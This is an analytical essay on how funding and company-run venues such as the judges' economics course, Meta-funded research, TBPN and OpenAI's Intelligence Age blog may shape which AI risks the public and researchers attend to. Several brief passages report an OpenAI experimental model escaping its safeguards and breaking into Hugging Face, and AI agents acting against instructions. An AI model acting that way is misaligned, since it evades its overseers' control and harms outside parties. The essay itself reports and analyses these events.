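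This comparison could still mislead if judges signed up just as their views were changing. Ash and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the course was popular with judges of all backgrounds, often had more applicants than places, and admitted judges in the order they applied. The Intercept (2018) describes a version of the study that matched attendance records from George Mason University with 380,000 appeal court cases. It found that judges suddenly became more likely to vote against labour and environmental agencies after they attended, which a gradual shift in their politics would not normally produce.

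After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave harsher criminal sentences. An earlier version also reported that they favoured weaker enforcement of competition law. A 2017 draft found that, after a Supreme Court ruling gave judges more freedom in sentencing, those who had taken the course gave sentences that were 20%, or about ten months, longer. It also found that judges who had never attended began to use more economic language after sitting with colleagues who had.

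This is the strongest evidence that a sponsored venue can change real decisions, but it measures the effect of the course, not of the sponsors' money. Econlib's *Ideas Have Consequences* quotes the researchers' view that economics was especially persuasive because it is a rigorous social science. If so, the same course might have had the same effect with public funding, and the sponsors' contribution would have been to ensure that judges studied economics in depth rather than ecology or labour history. The course was also intensive, so someone who skims a magazine essay is unlikely to change as much as these judges did.

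### How much readers discount sponsored work

The judges' course raises the question of whether people would resist a sponsor's ideas if they knew about the money. Experiments on doctors and economists suggest they would, at least when judging a research finding.

In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues asked 269 American doctors to read summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and what the summary disclosed about its funding. Doctors recognised the more rigorous trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs those trials supported. But when the summary said a drug company had paid for a trial, they rated it as less rigorous, had less confidence in it and were less willing to prescribe the drug. NEJM Clinician reports that the doctors had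 the most confidence in trials funded by the US government's National Institutes of Health.

Company funding lowered doctors' confidence even in large, well-designed trials. This worried the researchers, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funding, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012). But doctors have some reason to discount a sponsored trial that looks sound, because Cochrane's reviewers concluded that standard quality checks miss an industry bias. The size of the effect in ordinary practice is less certain. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) explains that participants knew the trials were invented and the study was about funding disclosures, which probably made them pay more attention to funding than they would at work.

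*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reaction to economics papers. The researchers surveyed economists and a representative sample of the American public, and randomly varied whether the author had a financial, professional or ideological interest in the result. These conflicts of interest reduced trust in the findings by 28% on average. Using a model of how trust relates to a paper's value, the researchers estimated that a paper with a conflict is worth 61% as much to readers as one without.

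Trust depended heavily on the details of the conflict. It fell by about half when a disclosure revealed that the company supplying the data could review the results, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research*. When the disclosure stated that the company had given up this right, trust rose by 12%. ProMarket reports that trust also fell further when readers learned the size of a payment, which was $400,000. Experts were more forgiving of conflicts in their own field. Economists who study competition between firms were less bothered than financial economists by conflicts in competition research, but more bothered by conflicts in finance research. A sponsor may therefore lose the least credibility among specialists in the subject.

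Outside experiments, readers also seem to give research less weight when they learn that an author has a conflict of interest. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* examined medical articles published before a journal's policy required one of their authors to disclose a conflict elsewhere. Other researchers cited those articles less after the disclosure. The articles had not changed, so a difference in quality is unlikely to explain the fall.

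Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make the person who discloses it more biased. iMediaEthics' *Do Disclosures of Conflicts of Interest Make Matters Worse?* quotes Don Moore of the University of California, Berkeley, who worked on a study of this problem. He uses the term "moral licensing" for the way people who have been honest about a conflict then feel free to be a little more biased. If writers at a company magazine react this way, readers would need to be more sceptical of their work with a disclosure than without one.

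### Why disclosure helps less with the choice of topic

In their experiments, Kesselheim, Barrios and their colleagues asked people how far they believed a finding. If a sponsor influences only the choice of topics, readers have no false claims to discount. Suppose a company magazine publishes eight essays on criminals who misuse AI and none on the electricity its data centres use. A reader who knows who owns the magazine might give each essay only 61% of its normal weight, as Barrios's participants did with conflicted papers. That reader would still give criminal misuse the weight of almost five essays, and electricity none. Even a reader who thought all eight essays were wrong would have spent time thinking about crime.

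Readers can't correct for a magazine's choice of subjects unless they know what it left out, and they can't learn that from an owner's name at the foot of the page. A disclosure could even make them less alert. If it includes a promise that the company won't review articles before publication, readers may trust the magazine more, as they did when a data supplier gave up its right to review. The promise would protect each writer's conclusions, but the company could still choose an editor who prefers some subjects to others.

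Knowing who owns a magazine may also put some people off reading it, and McCombs's example from Taipei suggests that obvious control can weaken a broadcaster's influence over how voters see candidates. Researchers could test whether knowing the owner weakens a magazine's influence by giving people the same magazine with and without its owner's name, then asking them to rank several risks instead of rating the articles.

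### What Americans fear about AI

If company venues strongly influenced the public, we might expect people's worries about AI to resemble the subjects those venues prefer. Poll results on those worries are mixed, partly because the answers depend heavily on the question.

Public concern about AI rose before most of the current debate. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Anything AI companies have published since 2023 has therefore had little visible effect on overall concern, though it may have kept it from rising or falling.

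Park finds that more Americans now fear job losses from AI, and Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) finds similar pessimism across 37 countries. In a September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans were optimistic about AI's scientific benefits but worried about jobs, and wanted to slow the technology down but not stop it.

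Many people also take much more dramatic warnings seriously. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

The preference for blaming people looks convenient for AI companies because it resembles the way tobacco and oil companies shifted responsibility to their customers, although "people" could include the AI companies themselves. In the same poll, 86% of respondents supported making these companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. If companies have tried to persuade the public that careful users and voluntary codes are enough, they have not succeeded.

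### What candidates campaigned on

The campaign for the November 2026 US midterm elections is another measure of which risks people took seriously. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to its clients, lists three AI issues that candidates of both parties raised: job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and the safety of children who use chatbots.

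Data centres were especially prominent. Greenwood's *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (2026) reports that more than 700 candidates ran digital advertisements about them. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) says that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia took tough positions on data centres in their platforms. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races with advertisements about AI or holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption in Washington. Some candidates warned of AI's dangers more generally. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and wanted Democrats to continue with this message, so it had a reason to make the trend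 look impressive.

Campaigns usually test a message before they spend money on it, so these advertisements are some evidence of what voters cared about, but they also reflect where the parties disagreed. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic). The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A Democrat could therefore attack a Republican opponent more easily over data centres than over the risk of extinction, whatever voters thought of either issue.

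AI mattered much less to people's votes than the advertisements might suggest. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes a Republican pollster who found that only 1% of voters named AI as the issue that drove their vote. Yet opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. People can feel strongly about AI when asked about it in a poll or on a ballot, but rarely think about it otherwise. The 1% is therefore a better measure of AI's place on the public agenda than the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival.

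### Who company venues may be reaching

People can worry about electricity costs without reading about them in a magazine because they get a bill every month, and those who live near a planned data centre are likely to know about it. In a May poll cited by Newsweek, seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre in their area. Electricity bills and data centres became election issues despite whatever AI companies published on other subjects. The polls can't show whether opposition would have been stronger without the companies' efforts.

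Extinction is different because nobody can observe it in advance, so people depend on others to tell them how likely it is. AI executives are among those who have warned of it. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) presents another poll as a sign that the public believes them. Mills reports that the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily also thinks executives' warnings about jobs and other risks have added to people's anxiety.

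This would be an example of company speech reaching a mass audience, but the evidence for it is thin. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. They might still believe a warning that seems to go against the speaker's interests, or they might have heard it from someone else. The poll also followed news about AI agents acting against their instructions, which could have frightened people regardless of what executives said. These polls also can't show whether fear of extinction distracts people from present harms, but other researchers have tested this in an experiment.

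A company's essays and seminars are more likely to reach officials, journalists and researchers than the average voter, and these groups may have different concerns. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to investigate exports of advanced chips, military uses of AI, cyberattacks and how companies test their models before release. Apart from safety in a broad sense, candidates did not emphasise these subjects to voters. This is only one firm's forecast, and Congress has its own reasons to care about exports and war. But it suggests that sponsored essays and seminars could influence what officials discuss without this showing up in a national poll. The Manne course reached almost half of the federal judges, and a poll of the general public in those years would probably not have detected it.

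## Measurements of company money in AI and social media research

Officials often ask university researchers how dangerous a technology is. Since 2020, several groups have studied how many of these researchers have ties to technology companies, how often other scientists cite company-funded work, and which risks that work covers. Their studies cover AI and social media, where companies also control much of the data and many of the systems that researchers want to study.

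### Funding of computer science professors

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, examined the public CVs and web pages of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They recorded whether each professor had ever received a grant or award from any of fourteen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received one. The other 118 had published too little information, so the share among all 267 could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. The 52% may be too high, because one listed grant was enough to classify a professor as company-funded, but ruling out such funding required a fairly complete CV.

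Among professors who had published on the ethics or fairness of AI, 19 of the 33 with known funding (58%) had received direct funding from companies. The figure rises to 32 (97%) if it includes those who had ever worked for one of the companies, even as interns, or whose graduate studies a company had helped to pay for. But the share with direct funding was the same among all AI professors (48 of 83, or 58%). Companies therefore seem to have funded AI researchers in general rather than seeking out those who wrote about ethics.

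The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla drew on the history of tobacco to identify four purposes that research funding can serve: making a company look responsible, influencing universities, steering researchers' questions, and finding sympathetic academics. They then looked for parallels among technology companies. The tobacco companies' research council boasted in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 papers, although most of its money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Google has similarly publicised the number of papers it has released on responsible AI. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for one of the fourteen companies. The exception, a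 workshop on financial services, featured the heads of AI at four banks.

Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the technology companies are deliberately trying to influence academics, because they have no internal documents like those from the tobacco lawsuits. They admit that they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because colleagues who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway research. The comparison is not evidence about what a grant from Google does, though it may have made those colleagues take the question more seriously. Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google, which would count as a tie under the broader of his two measures.

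### Company-funded papers at AI conferences

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) looked at the funding of individual papers, because a grant that a professor received ten years ago may have nothing to do with what that professor writes today. They checked the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data. From 2018 to 2022, companies funded about 10% of papers, while public bodies and non-profits funded about 51%.

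These figures are compatible with the much higher share of professors who have taken company money, since a professor with one Google grant in a long career may have thanked Google in only a few papers. Acknowledgements also understate the role of companies, because authors sometimes forget to mention a funder, and a paper by a company's own staff may count as unfunded if it has no outside funder to thank.

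| Measure | Company-funded | Public or non-profit funding | No funding acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Mean citations | 304 | 171 | 49 |
| h5-index | 570 | 893 | 380 |

The median company-funded paper had almost twice as many citations as the median paper with public or non-profit funding. This is a fairer comparison than the share of high-impact papers, which Gnewuch and Ruas report as 12% for company-funded papers and 4% and 2% for the other groups. Those shares are misleading because the threshold for high impact differed between groups. It was based on the h5-index, the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each, and was 570 citations for company-funded papers but 893 for papers with public or non-profit funding.

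Company-funded papers may attract more citations because companies fund researchers who are already well known or produce widely used tools. For example, researchers who use PyTorch, a software library created by Meta, often cite the paper that introduced it. The correlation between funding and citations was 0.133, so funding accounts for less than 2% of the variation in citations between papers, not the 13.3% that Gnewuch and Ruas state.

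They also measured whether researchers cite company-funded papers disproportionately often. Their "citation preference ratio" divides the citations a group of papers received by the number it would have received if every paper were cited equally often. For instance, if a tenth of all papers received 15% of the citations, their ratio would be 1.5. The ratio for company-funded papers had risen above 1 by 2021.

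The evidence that company-funded research is insular is much weaker. To measure insularity, Gnewuch and Ruas took the share of citations in company-funded papers that went to other company-funded papers, and subtracted the average share across all three groups. The difference was 2 percentage points, but the other two groups had an even stronger tendency to cite papers from their own group. This measure therefore does not support the claim that company-funded research is more insular.

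Company-funded papers also cited slightly newer work, which was 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 years for papers with public or non-profit funding. This difference of about seven weeks might just reflect the papers' subjects, since more than half of the company-funded papers were about language or computer vision, where methods change quickly.

Frequent citation could help company-funded methods spread, as in the models of industrial selection, but it does not show what the papers concluded or whether the money changed them. The conferences may also have become a less useful guide to company research since 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas note that the reports on two important language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA, appeared online without going through a conference.

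### Which AI risks companies write about

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared the topics that companies and universities publish on. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The papers' authors worked at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. The team used an AI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. If a paper had authors from several institutions, each received part of the credit.

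Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies' most influential safety work was on alignment (getting a model to behave as intended) and on testing, which mostly happens before a model's release. Ethics and bias were far more prominent in the universities' research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. The citation counts understate OpenAI's influence because they omit one of its alignment papers, which has about 13,000 citations.

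Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight kinds of risk that arise when people use AI products. They found such words in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The gap is only two percentage points and varies greatly by subject, but they conclude that companies "severely neglect" these risks. The table gives their counts per 1,000 generative AI papers.

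| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Factual and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

The companies published proportionally less on medicine, misinformation and finance, but slightly more on the other five subjects combined. Some universities have medical and business schools, which may account for part of the difference. The results also depended heavily on the choice of search terms. For example, the search counted papers on "reward hacking" as research on how AI influences human behaviour, although the term refers to a model scoring well without doing what its developers wanted.

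Neither the companies nor the universities had published anything on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. This gap looks more like undone science than a failing peculiar to companies. The finding may also be out of date, because *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent increase in experiments on how people come to rely emotionally on AI.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' focus on alignment to commercial incentives and to a philosophy that emphasises unlikely but catastrophic events. A simpler explanation is that the companies own the models. Outsiders usually can't retrain the most capable ones to test whether that improves their behaviour, so we would expect companies to lead this research even if they didn't want to draw attention away from anything else.

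Companies also have the best data on how their products are used, including records of conversations and reports of safety incidents, so ownership does not explain why they publish so little on the subject. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies keep these data private because the data could reveal bias or manipulation and lead to lawsuits. This is plausible, but companies may still be doing the research. They revise their models in response to users' experiences, so they must study those experiences to some extent, and a count of publications misses any research they don't publish.

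We also can't tell from the count whether the emphasis on alignment is a mistake. Companies that publish on alignment mainly because it suits them may be drawing attention away from harms their products already cause. But if models that pursue the wrong goals are a serious danger, the universities may be neglecting an important risk.

### Undisclosed ties in social media research

Researchers have studied disclosure more closely for social media. In 2025, Bak-Coleman and colleagues reported that Meta's research blog named more than 1,000 recipients of the company's grants or fellowships, but that only 472 papers by independent academics acknowledged Meta's funding. The gap suggests that some recipients did not disclose the money. It can't show how many, because it compares people with papers, and a student with a fellowship might publish nothing while another recipient publishes ten papers.

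A later count by Bak-Coleman and colleagues is much better evidence. They took 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, and searched public records for ties between the 1,210 authors and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They counted funding, employment and collaboration with company staff within the three to five years covered by the journal's disclosure policy. They found ties for 49% of the articles, but only 20% of the articles gave any sign of one. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the authors should have disclosed.

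Most authors (79%) had no known tie. The share of articles with ties is higher than the share of authors with ties because an article counts if even one of its authors has a tie, and because authors who published often in these journals were more likely to have one. This could be because company support helps researchers publish in leading journals, or because companies approach researchers who are already successful.

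Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate that about 80% of the articles had an author, editor or reviewer with an industry tie. This figure is less certain because they assume that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named. It doesn't mean that companies influenced 80% of the research, since a recent collaboration with someone at Microsoft would count as a tie even for an article about Twitter.

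The count may also be too low. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that the public records they used for authors showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. They have not released their data, to avoid identifying individuals, so others can't easily check the count. They do list their own connections with the industry. For example, Jevin West was named on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, though he says he received none of the money.

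### From the design of platforms to the behaviour of users

The same researchers found that company ties were especially common in research on misinformation, much of which used experiments on why people share false headlines. Such ties were rare in research on how platforms and their networks work, which seems more likely to reveal harms caused by a platform's design. This difference fits the idea that companies direct attention towards users, but it is equally possible that researchers already interested in users found it easier to get company support.

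Ties to companies were about as common in research on mental health as in the articles overall. Leaked Meta documents had already suggested that Instagram harmed some teenagers, so this counts against the idea that companies simply avoid embarrassing subjects. Companies might still influence which questions researchers ask about mental health, but the count can't show whether they do, because it did not compare articles within a subject.

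Companies can also affect which questions researchers study through the data they release. Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain that platforms have usually let researchers see what people post and share, but have revealed very little about what they show each user or how their algorithms choose it. With such data, a researcher can study why someone shared a false story, but not why the platform showed it to them. Google, Facebook and Twitter also supported research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing dubious posts. These may be useful, but they make users responsible for solving the problem.

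Even this limited access has become harder to get. Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers used to follow posts on its platforms, and X told some academics to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. In an earlier Meta project, Social Science One, researchers waited almost two years for data. They had already written several papers with it when they learned that many users were missing. Nobody has evidence that Meta left them out on purpose, but the researchers had no other source to check the data against.

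### The 2020 election studies

Meta had to approve every experimental design in an academic collaboration on how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the 2020 US election. The researchers changed what some people saw or had them stop using the platforms for a few weeks. In one of the resulting papers, they concluded that people on Facebook saw many posts from like-minded sources, but that this did not make them more polarised.

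The strongest criticism of these studies is that their results may not apply under normal conditions. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the researchers did not disclose when they published. The measures reduced the amount of such content during the study, so the platforms may have been less harmful than usual. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to a factory that installs air filters only while someone is measuring its pollution.

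The collaboration's researchers had registered their plans in advance, which they cited as assurance that they "didn't hide any of the results". This reasonably answers the suspicion that Meta might have buried bad news, and one paper openly listed about three dozen departures from its plan. But it doesn't answer the criticism about the temporary measures, because readers can't learn from an analysis plan what the company changed on the platform while researchers were collecting the data.

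Bak-Coleman and colleagues also argue that Meta's research has applied stricter statistical standards to harms than to benefits. In one of the election experiments, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. The p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there was no real effect, was 0.015. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised it to 0.076, and the researchers treated the result as not significant. An earlier Meta study had accepted benefits to well-being with p-values of up to 0.1.

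This criticism is weaker because correcting for testing many outcomes is good practice, and the two studies had different authors and appeared fourteen years apart. Someone who reads both could still get a misleading impression, because the benefits were held to a less strict test.

### The trade-off for researchers

Researchers who refuse to work with companies to avoid these problems severely limit what they can study. Chesterman and Loy (2026) point out in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that companies produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. In 2021, Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind, as much as the US government allocated to all non-defence academic AI research. Researchers at poorer universities often depend on free versions of commercial systems, which a company can restrict or withdraw at any time.

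Chesterman and Loy think universities should stop trying to compete with companies in building AI and concentrate on judging whether research is trustworthy. But universities can't judge a model properly if its owner won't let them inspect it. Chesterman and Loy also support publicly funded computing centres. These would let academics run more of their own experiments, but not see a company's records of how people use its products.

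Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them, mainly about studies with human participants. Some did not trust research from companies. A policy manager at a non-profit said that AI labs have "business incentives" to make their models look robust, and that people believe the labs because they employ the best scientists. One academic thought companies doing risky research should be "more academic". Another participant said many people in AI safety are prejudiced in the opposite direction, because they think much of the good research has come from outside universities.

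Bo and colleagues suggest that non-profits could act as intermediaries between companies and academics, so academics could use company data under independent ethical oversight. This might protect researchers from commercial pressure, but companies would still have to agree to share the data. Only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, so the interviews are weak evidence of whether companies would accept this.

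The interviews also suggest that cost partly explains the emphasis on laboratory tests. One participant estimated that a paper based only on computer experiments costs less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 experiment on how people work with AI. In the survey, lack of time was a bigger obstacle than lack of money. Some students said that their supervisors discouraged research with human participants. Universities might therefore prefer laboratory tests even if companies gave them no money.

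To find out whether company money changes what academics study, researchers could compare the same people's topics before and after a grant, much as Bertrand and colleagues compared non-profits' comments before and after a gift. Abdalla and Abdalla's proposal that all researchers publish their full funding history would make this easier. A better test would compare the winners of a company's grant competition with applicants who narrowly missed, since the two groups probably had similar interests and abilities. But companies usually publish only the winners' names, so researchers would need the companies' help to identify the other applicants.

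## The magazines, shows and institutes that AI companies run

AI companies fund academics to study AI's risks, and also publish their own discussions of them. Unlike the tobacco companies, Anthropic and OpenAI put their names on what they pay for. In March 2026 Anthropic set up an institute to study how AI affects society. OpenAI bought a talk show in April, offered grants for policy ideas that spring, and launched a blog of long essays in August.

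| Venue | Place in the company | Independence promised | Risks it emphasises | Remedies it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBPN, a talk show | Reports to OpenAI's head of global affairs | The hosts choose topics and guests | None consistently; it mostly covers business | None consistently |
| Intelligence Age, a blog | Run by OpenAI's Strategic Futures team | Authors speak for themselves, not for OpenAI | Concentration of power, loss of human control | A balance of power, wide access to AI, narrow regulation |
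| OpenAI's policy grants | Announced by OpenAI's Global Affairs section | Applicants may challenge OpenAI's ideas | Unequal gains from AI, disruption of work | A public wealth fund, a shorter working week |
| Anthropic Institute | A division led by a co-founder | "Candid" reporting | Job losses, misuse, AI that improves itself | Measurement, early warnings, outside evaluators |

### TBPN

TBPN, short for Technology Business Programming Network, broadcasts live for three hours every weekday. Its hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, used to be investors and entrepreneurs, and their guests have included the heads of Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The audience is small but consists largely of company founders, investors and managers.

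When OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase, Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, wrote that TBPN would continue to choose its guests and make its own editorial decisions, and that the agreement explicitly protected this. She also planned to use the hosts' "comms and marketing instincts" outside the show. The hosts therefore cover the AI industry while helping OpenAI promote its products, which newspapers usually forbid their reporters to do. They report to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, whose job is to advance the company's interests with governments and the public.

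Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* quotes Coogan telling viewers, "We can say whatever we want because we're live". An owner can't edit live remarks in advance, but it can later cut the hosts' budget or replace them. The companies did not disclose the terms of the deal, so outsiders can't tell what TBPN could do if OpenAI broke its promise. Coogan also told viewers that he had known OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for about 13 years and that Altman had invested in his first company. The hosts may therefore have been sympathetic to OpenAI before the acquisition.

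TBPN had been profitable without outside investors. It expected $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025 and hoped to triple that in 2026. Under OpenAI, it is winding down its advertising, so it will depend on a single company instead of on advertisers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* puts the purchase price at more than $100 million, over twenty times the advertising revenue expected for 2025. Since OpenAI is giving up that revenue, it presumably wanted the hosts' skills and their access to an influential audience.

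Hunt (2026), in *OpenAI’s TBPN deal shows how talent, media, and influence are collapsing*, defends this kind of ownership. He argues that "the audience doesn't care who signs the checks" if the owner is committed to quality and employs people who know how to run media. Hunt is defending his own line of work, since he runs the media business of HubSpot, a software company that has bought several newsletters and podcasts. The German experiment with sponsored content partly supports his claim, but in the experiments on doctors and economics papers, conflicts of interest lowered readers' trust. Hunt also doubts that OpenAI has a suitable business model, because he thinks advertising and branded content would make it hard to keep the show independent. HubSpot's outlets instead make money by turning readers into potential customers.

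TBPN faced a difficult test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an experimental model had escaped its safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Columbia Journalism Review quotes Hays as saying on the show that "anywhere there's fear, there's also an opportunity for commercial solutions". This shifts attention from what OpenAI had done wrong to what companies could sell in response. But it is one remark by a former entrepreneur on a business show, and he might have said the same before the sale. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts his own podcast, was also more interested in the agents' ingenuity than in the legal questions. He compared the message board they had improvised to the army that Philip II of Macedon built for Alexander the Great.

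Researchers could test whether ownership matters by comparing how TBPN covered OpenAI and its rivals before and after April 2026. Comparing the guest lists would be even easier. Axios doubted that executives from competing companies would keep appearing, and their absence would change the show's range of views even if the hosts were fair.

Investors also run shows. Four venture capitalists host *All-In*, which has long promoted rapid, unregulated AI development. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Three days later, *All-In* released an episode called "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" One host, David Sacks, said that Coxon had offered no new evidence, and that groups shaping public opinion about AI ultimately wanted a federal department to regulate it.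 The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has committed billions of dollars to AI startups, produces *The a16z Show*, which Columbia Journalism Review describes as utopian about AI.

These investors dismiss or ignore a danger that people at the AI labs discuss openly, although both groups expect to profit from AI. A financial interest in AI is therefore not enough to predict which risks a venue will emphasise.

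### Intelligence Age

Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, launched its blog in August. He had helped write the Trump administration's early AI policies and often criticised both the government and the AI industry. According to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, his new job includes shaping the company's policy and internal governance. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, welcomed him, saying "we won't always agree on everything, which is a good thing".

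Posts on the blog carry a note that they give the authors' views and not OpenAI's. The note protects the company from having to answer for the posts, but it doesn't give the authors a right to publish something the company dislikes. Asirvatham and Mokski, who wrote two of the first four posts, describe the blog as a platform for "independent voices" and also mention that they manage teams at OpenAI. Ball wrote the other two, so no outsider had contributed by the time the fourth appeared in November.

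In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) calls concentration of power the largest and most serious category of risk in the long run. He argues that governments have always depended on soldiers and police to enforce their orders, officials to administer them, and workers to fund them through taxes. Any of these groups could refuse to cooperate, so rulers had to bargain with them. If machines can fight, administer and produce the revenue, rulers may no longer need to bargain. People could still vote but have no way to make the government respect the result.

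Ball's answer comes from the American founders, who set ambitious people and institutions against one another so that none could dominate. He wants people to have broad access to AI, but he does not want to spread power as widely as possible, because any malicious person could then easily harm millions. He wants people to answer for misusing AI, with collective action only on a small category of serious risks. When AI systems endanger bystanders, someone should be able to trace the systems' actions to a responsible person or organisation.

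Some of this suits OpenAI. The company sells broad access to AI, and narrow regulation would leave it freer. Making individuals responsible for misuse is also a familiar way of shifting blame to customers. But tracing harm to a responsible organisation could make OpenAI liable for what its agents do. Ball also writes that no company or small group of companies should control the economy, and OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in the spring, is an obvious example of a company that might. His emphasis still suits OpenAI, because he explains in detail how a government could escape its citizens' control and says much less about how an AI company could.

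He also cites the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that AI agents can do things their "operators did not anticipate or authorize", but doesn't mention that the operator was OpenAI, his employer. OpenAI had already disclosed this, so he wasn't hiding it, but his wording presents the company's failure as a general fact about AI agents.

*The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) adapts a lecture Ball gave at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his claim that people in the AI industry privately think machines will inevitably run companies and governments, though not all of them want this. Ball countered that the same people would have predicted far more unemployment by now than there is. He admitted that he might be wrong, and that if companies run by AI began to beat those run by humans, "many foundational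 tenets of liberalism" might have to be abandoned.

This is real criticism of the industry that employs him, but it is close to OpenAI's own position. Twelve days after the essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It describes human control as a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Ball may have persuaded them, since influencing policy is part of his job, or he may have expressed a view the company already held. Either way, the note separating his views from OpenAI's matters less because the two largely agree.

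The other two posts are about the economy. *OpenAI员工长文*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, summarises "The Eternal Complement", in which Asirvatham and Mokski argue that good ideas are worth little without the laboratories, money and organisations to carry them out. They say that once AI produces ideas faster than people can test them, equipment, factories and power will be scarce. They therefore treat energy as something progress may need more of, whereas a household near a data centre might care more about who pays for it. In their second essay, on the future of firms, they ask whether AI will give workers more or less control over their work and whether it will widen differences in pay.

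### OpenAI's policy grants

OpenAI is offering grants alongside a paper of policy proposals. The proposals include a four-day working week, a public wealth fund and universal access to AI tools, according to Superhuman AI's *OpenAI's plan for the Intelligence Age*. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI offers up to $100,000, and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, for work that "builds on these and related policy ideas". By June it had received more than 400 responses and was choosing potential recipients. It also planned to hold discussions at a new venue in Washington.

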